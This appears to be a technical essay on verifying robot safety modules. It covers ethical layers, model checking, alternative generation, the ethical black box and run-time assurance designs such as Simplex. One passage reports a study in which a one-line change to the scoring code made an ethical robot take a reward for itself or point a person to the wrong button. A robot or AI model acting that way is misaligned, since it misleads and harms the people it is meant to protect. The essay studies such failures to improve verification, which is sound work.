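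The corrected properties follow from the comparison rule. If the module selects task 1, then task 1 beats task 2 on the first criterion that separates them. Task 2 cannot be better for the human, because the module compares the tasks on that criterion first. If task 2 is better for the ordered objective, task 1 must be better for the human. If task 2 is better for the robot's own safety, task 1 must be better for the human or for the ordered objective. The results therefore hold as Bremner and colleagues explain them in words, at least for the rule as they describe it.

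### From three tasks to five

Bremner and colleagues checked the module with two and three tasks. They argue that three are sufficient because the ethical layer generates three additional tasks when it predicts that the human will come too close to danger. This reason does not support the claim, because the layer adds these tasks to those the core controller has already proposed. In the trials in which the robot rescued a "human", the module compared five tasks, two from the core controller and three from the layer's own planner.

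Running the same check with five tasks would have been impractical. Five tasks form ten pairs, and even if every comparison is transitive, there are up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations of inputs, more than four billion times as many as for three tasks.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the reasoning about the three laws compares the selected task with one other task at a time. The selected task has to beat every other task, so the reasoning works for a list of any length.

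Three tasks are also enough to show that the module always selects something, as long as one task in every pair beats the other. With more tasks, the module could fail to find a best one only if some of them beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer circle, so ruling out circles of three rules out all of them.

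This argument applies to the rule as written, but the checker never ran the program with four or five tasks. It would have missed a programming mistake that appears only with a longer list, such as a loop that stops after the third task. The robot did choose correctly among five tasks in the rescue trials, which is some evidence against such a mistake.

### The gap between the model and the code

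A person can prove the main properties of such a simple rule in a few lines, so the model checker is most useful for showing that the program follows the rule, though how much it shows depends on what it checks.

In 2015 the checker ran the Java program itself, but this was a new program, not the one that had controlled the e-pucks. In 2019 the robot used the module that the team verified, but the checker worked on a model extracted from the module's Python code. To make automatic extraction easier, the team restricted how programmers could write the module. For example, the body of a rule could contain only a simple sequence of steps, with no loops or "if" statements.

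The result still depends on an accurate translation. Most BDI languages have a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does, but the team's Python library did not, so they had to supply one based on how the library was meant to work. If their definition or translator was wrong, the model could behave differently from the robot.

The model also left out some of the Python code. The team treated the functions that compare distances and apply the thresholds as part of a black box, and the checker supplied every result they could return. If a programmer reversed one of these functions, so that it preferred the task that left the human closer to danger, the model would not change and all the proofs would still succeed. Model checking can therefore expose a reversed priority in the module's rules, but not a reversed comparison of distances. Ordinary tests would easily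 find a reversed comparison, since each function needs only two distances and a threshold. The physical trials would probably have exposed it too.

For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a model checker that works directly on Python code. They also acknowledge that Java Pathfinder was not an ideal choice. It is slow because it was built to check real programs, and they used it on a model, so they accepted the slowness without the benefit of checking the actual code. The translation work is reusable, however, so a programmer who writes another module with the library only has to list its inputs and calculations before checking it automatically. The public mcapl repository includes this verification software and an ethical governor.

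### Checking whether the rules are right

Dennis and Fisher suggest using specific scenarios to investigate whether a system's rules are good. An engineer describes a situation in which the right action is clear and checks that the system chooses it.

They had done this for an uncrewed aircraft that needs to make an emergency landing. The possible landing sites were an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines and a field with people in it. The checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the road only if the empty field was not available. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes two other checks on the aircraft. In one, the plans had no content and the checker varied which ethical principles each would violate, much as in the 2015 check of the engine alone. In the other, the checker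 varied whether the plans succeeded.

A scenario can expose a problem that a proof about the rules would miss. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, presented a system whose ethical rules can change with the situation. Dennis and Fisher later described using it for a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people during a fire. The system followed the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology and forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The designers gave "the lights are on" a score of −1 because lighting uses electricity, and gave "people are safe" a score of 10.

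At night, people could leave the house only if the lights were on. This made the lights a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, so the system ruled out the evacuation. The system had applied the principle correctly, and a proof that it always does so would have succeeded, but a check that the house always evacuates people during a fire would have failed. The designers first disagreed about how to fix this, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on.

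### Verification in 2025 and 2026

*Formal Raising* (2026) extends the kinds of rules that engineers can check. It describes a method by Ghosh and Smith that classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and uses model checking to analyse the resulting behaviour. Obligatory actions could include helping someone. The method accounts for changes in the surroundings and for several agents acting together, and Ghosh and Smith demonstrated it on an uncrewed aircraft.

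*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticises ethical governors and consequence engines for evaluating only individual actions or short plans. It proposes measuring how far a system's behaviour departs from what is acceptable over a whole sequence of actions. This could help with cases like the robot's move to the corner, but the search would be much larger because a checker would have to cover sequences of decisions as well as combinations of inputs.

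Other designers have added machine learning to the safety module. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules and a mechanism for overriding the controller. Engineers could verify the rules by checking them for every possible risk estimate, as in the earlier studies, but this would not show that the estimates were accurate.

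*HELIX* (2026) presents a system that translates a mathematical formula into low-level code and proves that the code computes the formula correctly. One example is a safety monitor for a moving robot, which checks a safety constraint using data such as the robot's position and speed. This links the model to the code much more strongly than in the 2019 study, where the team had to trust the translation. The proof doesn't cover the last step, from low-level code to processor instructions, because no formally verified tool yet exists for it. It also assumes that the formula correctly models what makes the robot safe.

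*Safe-ROS* (2025) is probably the closest recent parallel to the two earlier studies. It describes a nuclear inspection robot whose safety function is separate from its main controller. The developers formally verified that function against one requirement, that the robot stops when it is too close to an obstacle, but did not formally establish that the whole system was safe. Their safety function is simpler than the 2019 module because it does not have to rank tasks and its one response, stopping, is always available.

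## When the core controller has to supply the alternatives

In the fridge example, neither of the core controller's two proposals can save the person, so better rules in the safety module would not help. The NAO robot that Bremner and colleagues tested faced the same problem. Its core proposed walking to object A or to object B. When a "human" headed for A, which was dangerous, the simulation predicted that they would come within the 1.5-metre threshold whichever object the robot walked to. If the ethical layer could only have moderated the core's proposals, it would have had to choose between two tasks that were both predicted to fail.

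One remedy is to have the core controller generate more alternatives. The Bristol group's robots do this in two ways, using either a fixed grid of positions or positions chosen to block a person's path.

### A grid of positions

The 2014 ethical robot, an e-puck, moved around a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A tracking system gave it the positions of the hole and the other robots. The e-puck that stood in for a person had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it. Because that e-puck used infrared sensors to avoid collisions, the ethical robot could rescue it by driving close enough to make it turn away.

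Every half second, the consequence engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of the robot's candidate actions. Each candidate was a point for the robot to drive to. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half second, enough for about 30 candidates. Covering the whole arena with points roughly 20 centimetres apart would have required about 11 × 9 = 99 points, more than three times that limit. Winfield and colleagues therefore used a 6 by 5 grid with the same spacing, covering one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal.

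When there was only one "human", the robot always diverted it. When there were two, it rescued both in 3 of 33 runs, only one in 16 and neither in 14. The team deliberately left out any rule about whom to save first, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule.

In the 14 runs where the robot saved nobody, it had enough time to rescue one of the "humans". Winfield and colleagues saw in videos of the trials that the robot sometimes started towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither in time. Winfield (2025) attributes this "dithering" to the robot being able to change its decision every half second. The robot had often begun a move that would have worked if it had continued, so the problem was probably not a lack of candidate actions. A rule that made the robot stick to its first choice might have fixed it.

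The group's descriptions differ on which component produced the list. Bremner and colleagues say that in the 2014 approach the controller suggested all possible tasks. Winfield's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the consequence engine as "capable of generating and testing next possible actions". The robot would have behaved the same either way, because the list was the same in every trial.

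A fixed grid is about the easiest kind of list to test, wherever it comes from. An engineer can read the 30 points and check that the program submits all of them at every decision. But the designers used some knowledge about danger even for this list, because they placed the grid around the hole. If someone moved the hole to the other side of the arena, the program would still submit all 30 points, but most of them might be useless for a rescue.

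### Positions on the person's path

For their NAO robots, Vanderelst and Winfield replaced the grid with a list of at most five positions. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained two small tables, A and B, either of which could be dangerous. In their 2017 article, the core controller produces the list in four steps:

1. It compares the direction in which the "human" is looking with the directions of A and B, and takes the closer match as their destination.
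2. It predicts that they will walk there in a straight line.
3. It lists A, B and three evenly spaced points along that line.
4. It removes any position that the robot could not reach before the "human" does.

If the "human" is standing still, the list contains only A and B. The ethical layer then simulates each alternative, scores the outcomes and can override the robot's current destination.

In the trials, the robot stopped the "human" on the way to the dangerous table, even though this took the robot closer to the danger than the "human" was, and even when the "human" had ordered it to go elsewhere. Vanderelst and Winfield give speed as one reason for keeping the list short, since each extra alternative takes time to simulate. They also cite research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at once.

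But a robot can walk to a table without working out where a bystander is going. The core now assumes that people come to harm by walking straight to a dangerous place, and it has a method for preventing this, which is to stand in their way. This safety knowledge is outside the safety module.

Suppose a person walks towards A while looking at a friend standing near B. The core infers that the person is going to B, so it places all three points on the wrong path. The layer's simulation seems to use the same predicted path, so it would also show the person arriving safely at B. The layer would then compare the alternatives correctly, find no danger and let the robot carry on.

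### The same generator inside the ethical layer

An earlier version of the work put this knowledge on the other side of the boundary. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, describe nearly the same experiments, with the same arena, the same robot speeds and the same way of choosing the five positions. The main difference is which component does the first two jobs:

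| Job | 2016 version | 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Infer where the person is going | Ethical layer | Core controller |
| List the positions to consider | Ethical layer | Core controller |
| Simulate each alternative | Ethical layer | Ethical layer |
| Score the outcomes | Ethical layer | Ethical layer |

The two designs look the same to someone watching the trials, but they differ in how an engineer can test the layer. In the 2016 design, the engineer can replace the core with a small test program, supply the position and gaze of an imaginary person walking towards danger, and check that the layer sends the robot into the person's path. The engineer can repeat this for thousands of starting positions without running any of the core's code.

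In the 2017 design, the same test needs the core, because the layer only considers blocking positions that the core has proposed. The engineer could enter the three points by hand, but then the test would not show whether the robot comes up with a way to help.

The difference can also be stated in terms of availability. Let *G*(*s*) be the positions the generator produces from sensor data *s*. If the generator is inside the module, the module chooses from *C*(*w*) ∪ *G*(*s*), the core's proposals combined with its own. If *G*(*s*) contains an acceptable alternative whenever one exists, the module can choose it whatever the core proposes. If the generator is part of the core, *G* is part of *C*, and engineers have to establish availability separately for each core.

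The 2016 paper gives two other reasons for putting the generator in the layer. First, some alternatives are always worth considering in a particular place, whatever the robot's current job. A robot in a factory, for example, should always consider stopping someone who is approaching dangerous equipment, and a generator in the layer can guarantee that it considers this. Second, the generator can use the results of the simulation. If the simulation predicts that opening a door will hit someone, the generator can add the option of warning them first.

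In the 2017 article, the controller "was assumed to generate" the alternatives, which sounds more like a simplification than a recommendation. In 2019 Bremner and colleagues moved this task back into the layer, using a separate planner.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) also tested a generator inside the layer, but with different actions. In its game, a "human" has to step on one of two buttons, and only the robot has been told which is correct. The robot always considers five alternatives: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing at the left or right button. When the "human" heads for the wrong button, the robot points to the correct one.

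Vanderelst and Winfield changed one line of the scoring code and made the robot take the reward for itself. Another change to the same line made it point the "human" to the wrong button. The list of five alternatives was the same each time, so a test of the generator would have given the same result for the helpful robot and the harmful ones. The ranking therefore needs its own check, even if the list is excellent. A richer list makes that check more important, because an added action such as pointing can also be used to mislead people.

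### What the designer gives up

When the core has to supply the protective alternatives, the availability property depends on the core's code. To find out whether the 2017 robot will protect a person, a tester has to examine how its core compares gaze directions, predicts paths and removes unreachable positions. Suppose a person will reach a blocking position in 10 seconds and the robot can reach it in 9. If the core overestimates the person's speed by 20%, it predicts that they will arrive in about 8.3 seconds and removes the position. The ethical layer never receives that position, so testing the layer alone would not reveal the mistake.

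Any later change to the core can then reopen the safety argument, even one that seems unrelated to safety. An engineer might make the robot more responsive by limiting the core to three proposals per decision. The shorter list would still have the right format, but it might no longer include the positions that could save someone. If the core is a learned program, changing its proposals may require retraining it, which can alter much more of its behaviour than the engineer intended.

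Adding good alternatives can also cause problems if the module hasn't been verified with them. According to the 2017 article, the layer overrides the robot's destination only if the best alternative scores at least 0.2 more than the next best, a margin meant to prevent unnecessary switching. When nobody has given an order and an alternative keeps the "human" safe, its score depends only on the robot's own safety. For any position at least half a metre from the danger, that score is between 0.92 and 1, so two such alternatives are too close in score for the layer to override the destination.

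Two good blocking positions would therefore differ in score by less than 0.1. Under the rule as written, the layer would not override the robot's destination, and the robot could walk past both. If the list had only one good position, the robot would go there. The trials succeeded, so the code probably used a different comparison, perhaps the one in the 2016 version, which subtracts the lowest score from the highest. Checking the choice property would expose the problem if the check included lists with two good alternatives. Engineers who tested the layer only with lists from the old core could miss the problem.

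The module also becomes harder to reuse. The 2016 paper lists standardisation as an advantage of a separate layer, because engineers could use the same structure on many kinds of robot. If the generator is in the core, the layer loses that advantage for rules that require a robot to help. A module attached to a delivery robot whose core proposes only delivery routes would run without errors but never have a rescue to choose. The manufacturer would first have to write a generator for that robot.

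The same problem arises when the rules change. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that one robot could use different ethical layers for different users or situations. Suppose a family replaces a layer that covers only physical safety with one that also covers privacy. The new layer may need alternatives such as turning the camera away or leaving the room. If the core has to propose them, replacing the layer also means changing the core.

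Changing the core creates more testing work. The code for tracking people uses processing time that the robot may need for steering, and the new core could propose standing in someone's way at the wrong moment. Engineers therefore need to retest the robot's ordinary job and check that it doesn't block people who are in no danger.

Relying on the core to supply alternatives has another drawback, which Bremner and colleagues do not mention when they object to modifying the core. A separate module is most valuable when the core goes wrong, which is why Vanderelst and Winfield describe the layer as a fail-safe. But if the core freezes, it stops supplying all alternatives, including protective ones. A module with its own generator could still search for protective actions, provided that the sensors and the software that moves the robot were still working.

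The choice property still holds when the core supplies the alternatives, and engineers can still prove it without the core. The module can also still reject harmful proposals, so the change makes little difference for rules that the robot can satisfy by stopping. The module can record every decision in which all the alternatives were unsatisfactory. Engineers could use these records to find situations in which the core's list may be too short, although they would have to work out whether anything better had been possible.

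### The cost of listing everything

The core could list every possible move instead of predicting which ones will be useful. Dividing the 3 by 2.5 metre arena into 0.5 metre squares gives 6 × 5 = 30 positions, and 0.1 metre squares give 30 × 25 = 750. For two moves in a row, the finer grid gives 750 × 750 = 562,500 sequences.

The 2014 robot could simulate about 30 candidates every half second. The table shows how long each list would take at that rate and on a computer 100 times faster, assuming that a sequence of two moves takes no longer to simulate than one move:

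| What the core lists | Candidates | At the 2014 rate | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move, 0.5-metre squares | 30 | 0.5 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| One move, 0.1-metre squares | 750 | 12.5 seconds | 0.125 seconds |
| Two moves, 0.1-metre squares | 562,500 | 2 hours 36 minutes | 94 seconds |

A faster computer makes the fine grid practical for single moves but not for sequences. The NAO robot that stood in for a person in the 2017 trials had a top speed of only about 0.03 metres per second, but in 94 seconds it could walk 2.8 metres, almost the length of the arena.

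Sequences of actions matter when more than one person needs help. In the 2016 version of the NAO experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield added a second "human" and sent the two towards different dangerous tables. They thought a reasonable robot would first stop the one closer to danger and then try to stop the other. Their robot instead went to the slower one, who was farther from danger, because the layer looked for the single action with the best total outcome. They had not foreseen this and accepted that people could regard it as unethical. To find the better plan, the robot would have had to evaluate both moves together.

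Even a complete grid of positions leaves out everything a robot can do besides move. In the button game, for example, the robot helped by pointing. If the robot could do one of four things at each of the 750 positions, such as pointing left, pointing right, waving or standing still, there would be 3,000 single actions and 9 million sequences of two.

Bremner and colleagues conclude that listing every alternative will be impossible in most settings, because choosing a suitable grid is hard and evaluating so many alternatives takes a lot of computation. They are probably right about homes and hospitals. But a coarse grid may work better than these numbers suggest when the robot only needs to block someone's path. With 0.5-metre squares, every point in the arena is within about 0.36 metres of the centre of a square. In the NAO trials, the "human" stopped when the robot came within 0.5 metres,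 so 30 positions might have been enough if the robot could reach the right one in time.

A coarse grid also has an advantage over the three points on a predicted path because it doesn't depend on guessing where the person is going. If the guess is wrong, all three points may be useless, but the grid still covers the arena. The simulation could still lead to the wrong choice of position, but engineers can look for that fault in the module's predictions without examining how the core makes its list. For a small space and a simple task, a designer might reasonably prefer the grid's longer list.

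### Reasons to keep the generator in the core

The best argument for generating alternatives in the core is that the core has the most accurate information about what the robot can do. Suppose a person will reach a point on the way to the hole in 3 seconds, and the robot is 2 metres from that point. At 1 metre per second, the robot arrives in 2 seconds, soon enough to block the path. But if the robot is carrying a glass of beer on a tray and the core has limited its speed to 0.5 metres per second, it arrives in 4 seconds, which is too late.

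A generator in the safety module needs the current speed limit to avoid proposing a rescue that will fail. It may also need information on the remaining battery charge, whether the robot's arms are free and which movements its posture allows. The core already has this information because it uses it for ordinary work. Copying it into the module adds code to maintain, and the copy may become outdated when the robot changes. If engineers add a loudspeaker and update the core, a generator in the core could start proposing spoken warnings, but a generator in the module would need a separate update.

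A small, fixed interface could keep some of this advantage without moving all the safety knowledge into the core. The module would predict the person's path and send the core a request, such as which of ten points the robot can reach before given times. The core would return the reachable points with estimated arrival times. It would not need any information about holes, people or ethics, because the request is only about movement.

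This resembles the feedback in the 2016 design, where the part of the layer that evaluates alternatives can request more from the generator if none is satisfactory. Here, though, the request would cross the boundary between the module and the core.

Engineers could then test whether the core answers every request within a fixed time and includes exactly the points the robot can reach in time. They could run the same tests after each update and on each new robot. A requirement to "propose anything that might prevent harm" is much harder to test, because no one can list in advance everything that should count.

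Engineers could test the module separately, using a simple program that answers its requests correctly. If the module passes, they would still need to check whether the real core meets the requirement. Availability would still depend on the core, and a missing point could still kill someone, but engineers would know which part of the core to examine after a change.

The interface would limit the robot to the kinds of help its designers had thought of. If the module can query the core only about positions, it will never receive shouting a warning as an option. To add that option, engineers would have to change the interface, the module and the core, and then test all three again.

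## A safety module that plans its own alternatives

In the 2019 ethical layer built by Bremner and colleagues, the core controller proposes tasks that serve its goal. When none of them keeps a person safe enough, the layer's Planner Module adds tasks that might. The layer has three other modules. The Simulation Module predicts what each task would lead to, the Ethical Decision Module applies the rules, and a recorder called the ethical black box logs the process.

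### One cycle of the layer

Suppose the core proposes walking to object A or to object B. A is dangerous, and a person is walking towards it. One cycle of the layer then goes as follows:

1. The core's task layer sends the two tasks to the ethical layer.
2. The Simulation Module extends a line in the direction the person is walking and takes the object closest to that line as their destination. It then simulates both tasks and calculates how close the person and the robot would come to danger.
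3. The Ethical Decision Module finds that the person would end up too close to A under both tasks. It stores the belief that protective tasks are needed, and a rule that depends on this belief starts the Planner Module.
4. The Planner Module adds three points on the person's predicted path. The first is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are evenly spaced further along.
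5. The Simulation Module simulates walking to each of these points.
6. The Ethical Decision Module compares all five tasks and passes the best one to the action layer.

Standing in the way counts as a rescue because the simulation assumes that the person will stop when the robot is within half a metre. It also assumes that the person walks in a straight line and can't tell which objects are dangerous.

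When nobody is in danger, the cycle skips steps 3 to 5, and the module compares only the core's two tasks. In an emergency it compares five, far fewer than a fine grid of positions would produce. The planner can propose so few because most positions in the arena would make no difference to the person. It considers only those along the line the person is expected to walk.

The planner also responds only when a person is in danger. If someone orders the robot to walk to A while everyone else is standing still, the layer compares A with B and sends the robot to A, without looking for a safer way to obey.

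Bremner and colleagues kept the number of alternatives low partly so the robot could react quickly. Another advantage of planning on demand is that a fault in the planner can't disturb the robot's ordinary work unless something triggers the planner by mistake.

### The trials with NAO robots

The team tested the layer on two NAO robots, one of which stood in for a person. *Verifiable autonomy* (Bremner, 2019) dates the data to December 2017. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres, with A and B across from the robots' starting positions. Four cameras tracked the robots 30 times a second, and the ethical layer ran about once a second. The "human" walked at about 0.02 metres per second and the ethical robot at about 0.04, so the ethical robot had a good chance of getting in front.

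Object A was always the dangerous one. In the first four trials, coming within 1 metre of it counted as danger, but the team set the layer's thresholds at 1.5 metres to allow for errors in the simulation.

| Trial | The "human" | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stood still | A, from its own controller | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stood still | A, on the "human's" order | Went to A |
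| Save human | Walked towards A | B, from its own controller | Stopped the "human", then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Walked towards A | A, on the "human's" order | Stopped the "human", then went to A |
| Save human with extra rules | Walked towards A | B, from its own controller | Stopped the "human" closer to A, then went to B |

The robot followed the intended order of priorities. It avoided danger when it had no reason to approach it, accepted danger to obey an order, and delayed obeying an order when it had to protect the "human".

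Each row describes a single demonstration trial. Bremner and colleagues call these trials representative of several with the same settings, but don't report how many there were or whether any failed. The trials show that the layer can work on a physical robot, but not how often it does.

The "human" also never walked towards the safe object, so the trials did not test whether the planner would mistakenly send the robot into the path of a moving person who was in no danger.

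At 0.02 metres per second, the "human" takes 100 seconds to walk 2 metres, so the layer can make about 100 decisions in that time. A real person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers the same distance in less than 1.5 seconds, which leaves time for one or two decisions. To help someone walking at a normal pace, the layer would have to run much faster or predict danger much earlier. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that no ethical robots existed outside research and that this seemed unlikely to change for some years.

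### Choosing among five alternatives

In the "save human" trial, the Simulation Module predicted that the "human" would come within 1.5 metres of A if the robot walked to A, to B or to the third interception point. The first and second interception points would both keep the "human" far enough away, so they tied for best on the first criterion. Nobody had given an order, so the second criterion didn't apply. The third criterion was the robot's own safety. Both points would bring the robot within 1.5 metres of A, but the first was farther from A, so the module chose it.

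This choice leaves the robot almost no time to spare, because the first point is by definition the earliest one it can reach. Suppose the point is 0.6 metres ahead of the "human" and 1.2 metres from the robot. At the expected speeds, both take 30 seconds to get there. If the robot averages only 0.035 metres per second, it needs about 34 seconds and arrives too late.

The simulated travel times were inaccurate, and the robot approached the "human" from the side instead of meeting it on the path, but the rescue still worked. Each time the layer ran, it calculated new interception points from the latest tracked positions, so the robot's target shifted to compensate for the error. The stopping distance probably helped too, since the robot only had to come within half a metre of the "human".

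The last trial switched on the tie-breakers, including one that ranks meeting points with a longer wait higher if the "human" is far from danger. Points further along the path allow a longer wait, because each extra metre takes the "human" another 50 seconds and the robot at most another 25. The robot therefore gains at least 25 seconds of waiting time per metre. A point 0.4 metres beyond the earliest one would give the robot in the example at least 10 seconds to spare, enough to make up for the error in its speed.

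This time the module chose the second point, and the robot met the "human" on the path, but much closer to A. The team had also lowered both danger thresholds to 1 metre, because otherwise the module would have chosen between the two points based on the robot's own safety before reaching the tie-breaker. The robot gained time by giving up distance from the danger, and one demonstration can't show whether this would save more people. The team ran no separate trial of the other tie-breaker, which prefers a shorter walk when the "human" is close to danger.

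### The ethical black box

Bremner and colleagues could reconstruct these choices because the layer had recorded them. The idea comes from Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), which proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident.

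The recorder in the 2019 layer stores time-stamped entries of the robots' positions, the alternatives, the predicted results of each, and the beliefs and rules that led to the selection. This record contains more than sensor data alone, and it is easier to interpret because the decision module uses explicit rules instead of a single score.

The log is particularly useful for a layer with several parts that could fail. Suppose the robot doesn't prevent someone from walking into danger. If the decision module rejected an alternative that the simulation had marked as safe and chose a worse one, the decision rules are at fault. If the robot carried out a task that the simulation had marked as safe, the prediction or the robot's movement went wrong. If the simulation marked every alternative as harmful, the planner may have missed a rescue, but the log can't confirm this because it includes only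 the alternatives that the planner generated.

A recorder should not affect the robot's behaviour. Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* describes a design in which data flows only from the robot's controller to the recorder. An engineer who confirms that the connection is one-way can leave the recorder out of a proof about the robot's decisions.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for such recorders. Winfield (2025) describes trying one in a mock accident with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. Volunteers acted out the accident, and others investigated it using interviews and the recorder's data.

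### What the planner changes for testing

Adding the planner does not change the tasks the core controller proposes. The core still has to send its tasks to the layer and carry out the one it gets back, but it needs no code for predicting where people are going or choosing where to stand. Engineers can therefore test the layer's rescues without the core, as they could with the 2016 design.

The layer itself is now larger, and most of it has not been through formal verification:

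| Part of the layer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Simulation Module | The physical trials |
| Rule that starts the planner | The three trials in which the "human" walked towards A |
| Planner Module | The same three trials |
| Functions that compare distances with thresholds | The physical trials |
| Rules that select a task | Model checking with two and three tasks, and the physical trials |

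Bremner and colleagues explain that the decision module is the part that needs verification because it implements the ethical rules. This is reasonable for checking whether the robot follows its rules with the options it has, but a mistake in the planner can be just as harmful. If the planner put all three points behind the person, the decision module would have only five useless tasks to choose from.

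The rules covered by the proofs also differ slightly from those used in the trials. The team checked the rules that apply when a human has given an order, with the tie-breakers switched on. The first four trials ran without the tie-breakers, and the fifth had no order. This probably didn't affect the results, since the other versions only leave out one or more criteria. But without tie-breakers, the module has nothing to select when two tasks are equally good, so the proof that it always selects something doesn't cover the first four trials.

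The assumption that there are no exact ties also affects the planner, which is now partly responsible for generating tasks that don't tie on every criterion. In their supplementary material, Bremner and colleagues apply the assumption to every distance and time, and leave removing it to further work. The first two trials broke it, because the "human" stood still and was equally far from A whichever task the robot chose. This did no harm because the module moved on to the next criterion.

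The availability property has moved into the layer as well, as in the 2016 design. Here, though, *G*(*s*), the set of positions that the layer generates itself, is empty unless something starts the planner. To establish availability without relying on the core, engineers therefore have to show two things about every situation in which a rescue is possible and the core has not proposed one:

- The layer starts the planner.
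- At least one of the points in *G*(*s*) is an acceptable place for the robot to go.

Bremner and colleagues proved neither. The first would be fairly easy to check in part, because a simple rule starts the planner when a particular belief is present. A model checker could confirm that the rule always fires in that case. Ordinary tests would have to cover the code that compares the predicted distances with the threshold and adds the belief.

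A short argument mostly settles the second in the simple case of one person walking straight towards one danger. The person gets closer to the danger as they walk, so the earliest point at which the robot can stand in their way is also about the safest. If the robot can keep them far enough away by standing anywhere on the path, it should be able to do so at the planner's first point. Borderline exceptions arise because the person stops when the robot is still half a metre away. For example, if the robot starts 1 metre directly to one side, aiming at a slightly earlier point would stop the person about 2 centimetres sooner, even though the robot could not quite reach that point in time.

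The argument depends on the simulation being right about the person's destination and speed. It also doesn't address two people in danger at once or a person who walks around the robot. Tests can cover these cases. Dividing the arena into 0.25-metre squares gives 12 × 10 = 120 positions each for the robot and the person. With two possible destinations, that makes 120 × 120 × 2 = 28,800 cases, which a computer could run in 8 hours at one case per second, without using any of the core's code.

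The testers would need a way to judge whether each rescue had worked that doesn't depend on the layer's Simulation Module. Otherwise, a mistake in that module could cause both the layer and the testers to rate a bad point as good. A more detailed simulator, backed up by some physical trials, would be more reliable.

### Replacing the heuristic with a search

Bremner and colleagues say that the planner's method of choosing three points clearly does not generalise well, and that even in their arena the points are unlikely to be the best possible. Each new kind of danger would need its own method. If a person is about to drink from the wrong bottle, for example, there is no path for the robot to block.

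They suggest replacing the fixed method with machine learning, such as Bayesian optimisation. The planner would simulate a few plans, score the results, and fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that estimates the score of every untried plan and how uncertain each estimate is. It would then simulate a plan that looked promising or whose estimated score was still very uncertain. Repeating this could find good plans without simulating all of them, and without a designer having to specify in advance where to look.

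Bremner and colleagues identify a difficulty with this search. It needs a single score for each plan, but their decision module deliberately compares plans one criterion at a time. Suppose the score is the distance in metres that the person is inside the danger threshold, plus one tenth of the corresponding distance for the robot, and lower is better. A plan that keeps the person outside the threshold but takes the robot 1.2 metres inside scores 0.12. A plan that leaves the person 0.1 metres inside and the robot outside scores 0.1, so the search would prefer it, but the decision module would choose the first plan. Giving the robot's safety less weight makes such conflicts rarer, but no fixed weight above zero removes them all, because the difference for the person can always be small enough for the difference for the robot to outweigh it.

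The choice property would still hold, but the search could run out of time on the wrong plans and never add the safer one to the list.

Availability would become harder to establish. The current planner always produces the same points from the same data, and an engineer can explain in a few sentences why the first point should work. The engineer would have no such explanation for the result of a search, and if the search is random, it may find a rescue on one run and miss it on the next. Testers would then have to repeat each case many times and estimate how often the search fails.

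Keeping the three fixed points and letting the search add others could limit the loss. Adding alternatives can't make the best one worse, so the module would always choose a task that ranks at least as high as before. But this guarantee covers only the predicted outcomes. A search that tries hundreds of plans is more likely than a list of three to turn up one that the simulation wrongly rates as excellent, and the decision module would then choose it over a fixed point that would have worked.

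## Backup controllers and command filters

A planner like the one in the 2019 ethical layer has to find a suitable rescue for each emergency. Control engineers usually work out a simpler safe action in advance, such as braking, and give it to the safety module. The module passes the core controller's commands to the motors as long as the safe action would still work afterwards. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the module checks commands while the robot is running, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the core is safe.

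*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the safety rule now from a smaller set, *S*, from which the car can keep satisfying it, and the safety module must keep the car in *S*.

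If the robot starts in *S* and the module only passes commands that keep it there, the backup action is available at every later decision. The module keeps the robot away from situations that have no way out, so it doesn't need to handle them. Like the proof of the choice property, this argument holds for any core controller. But the guarantee is narrower than the availability property because it only covers harm that the backup action can prevent.

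### Simplex

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described a well-known design of this kind, called Simplex, in a 2001 article. Simplex combines an unverified core controller with a verified backup controller, and verified switching logic decides which one controls the robot. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

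In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not add, delete or change any. If the fast program finishes in time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, the system uses the result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

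A robot's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. Simplex only requires that the backup controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary controller uses simple control laws that were developed for the Boeing 747 and had been in use for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the 777 should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

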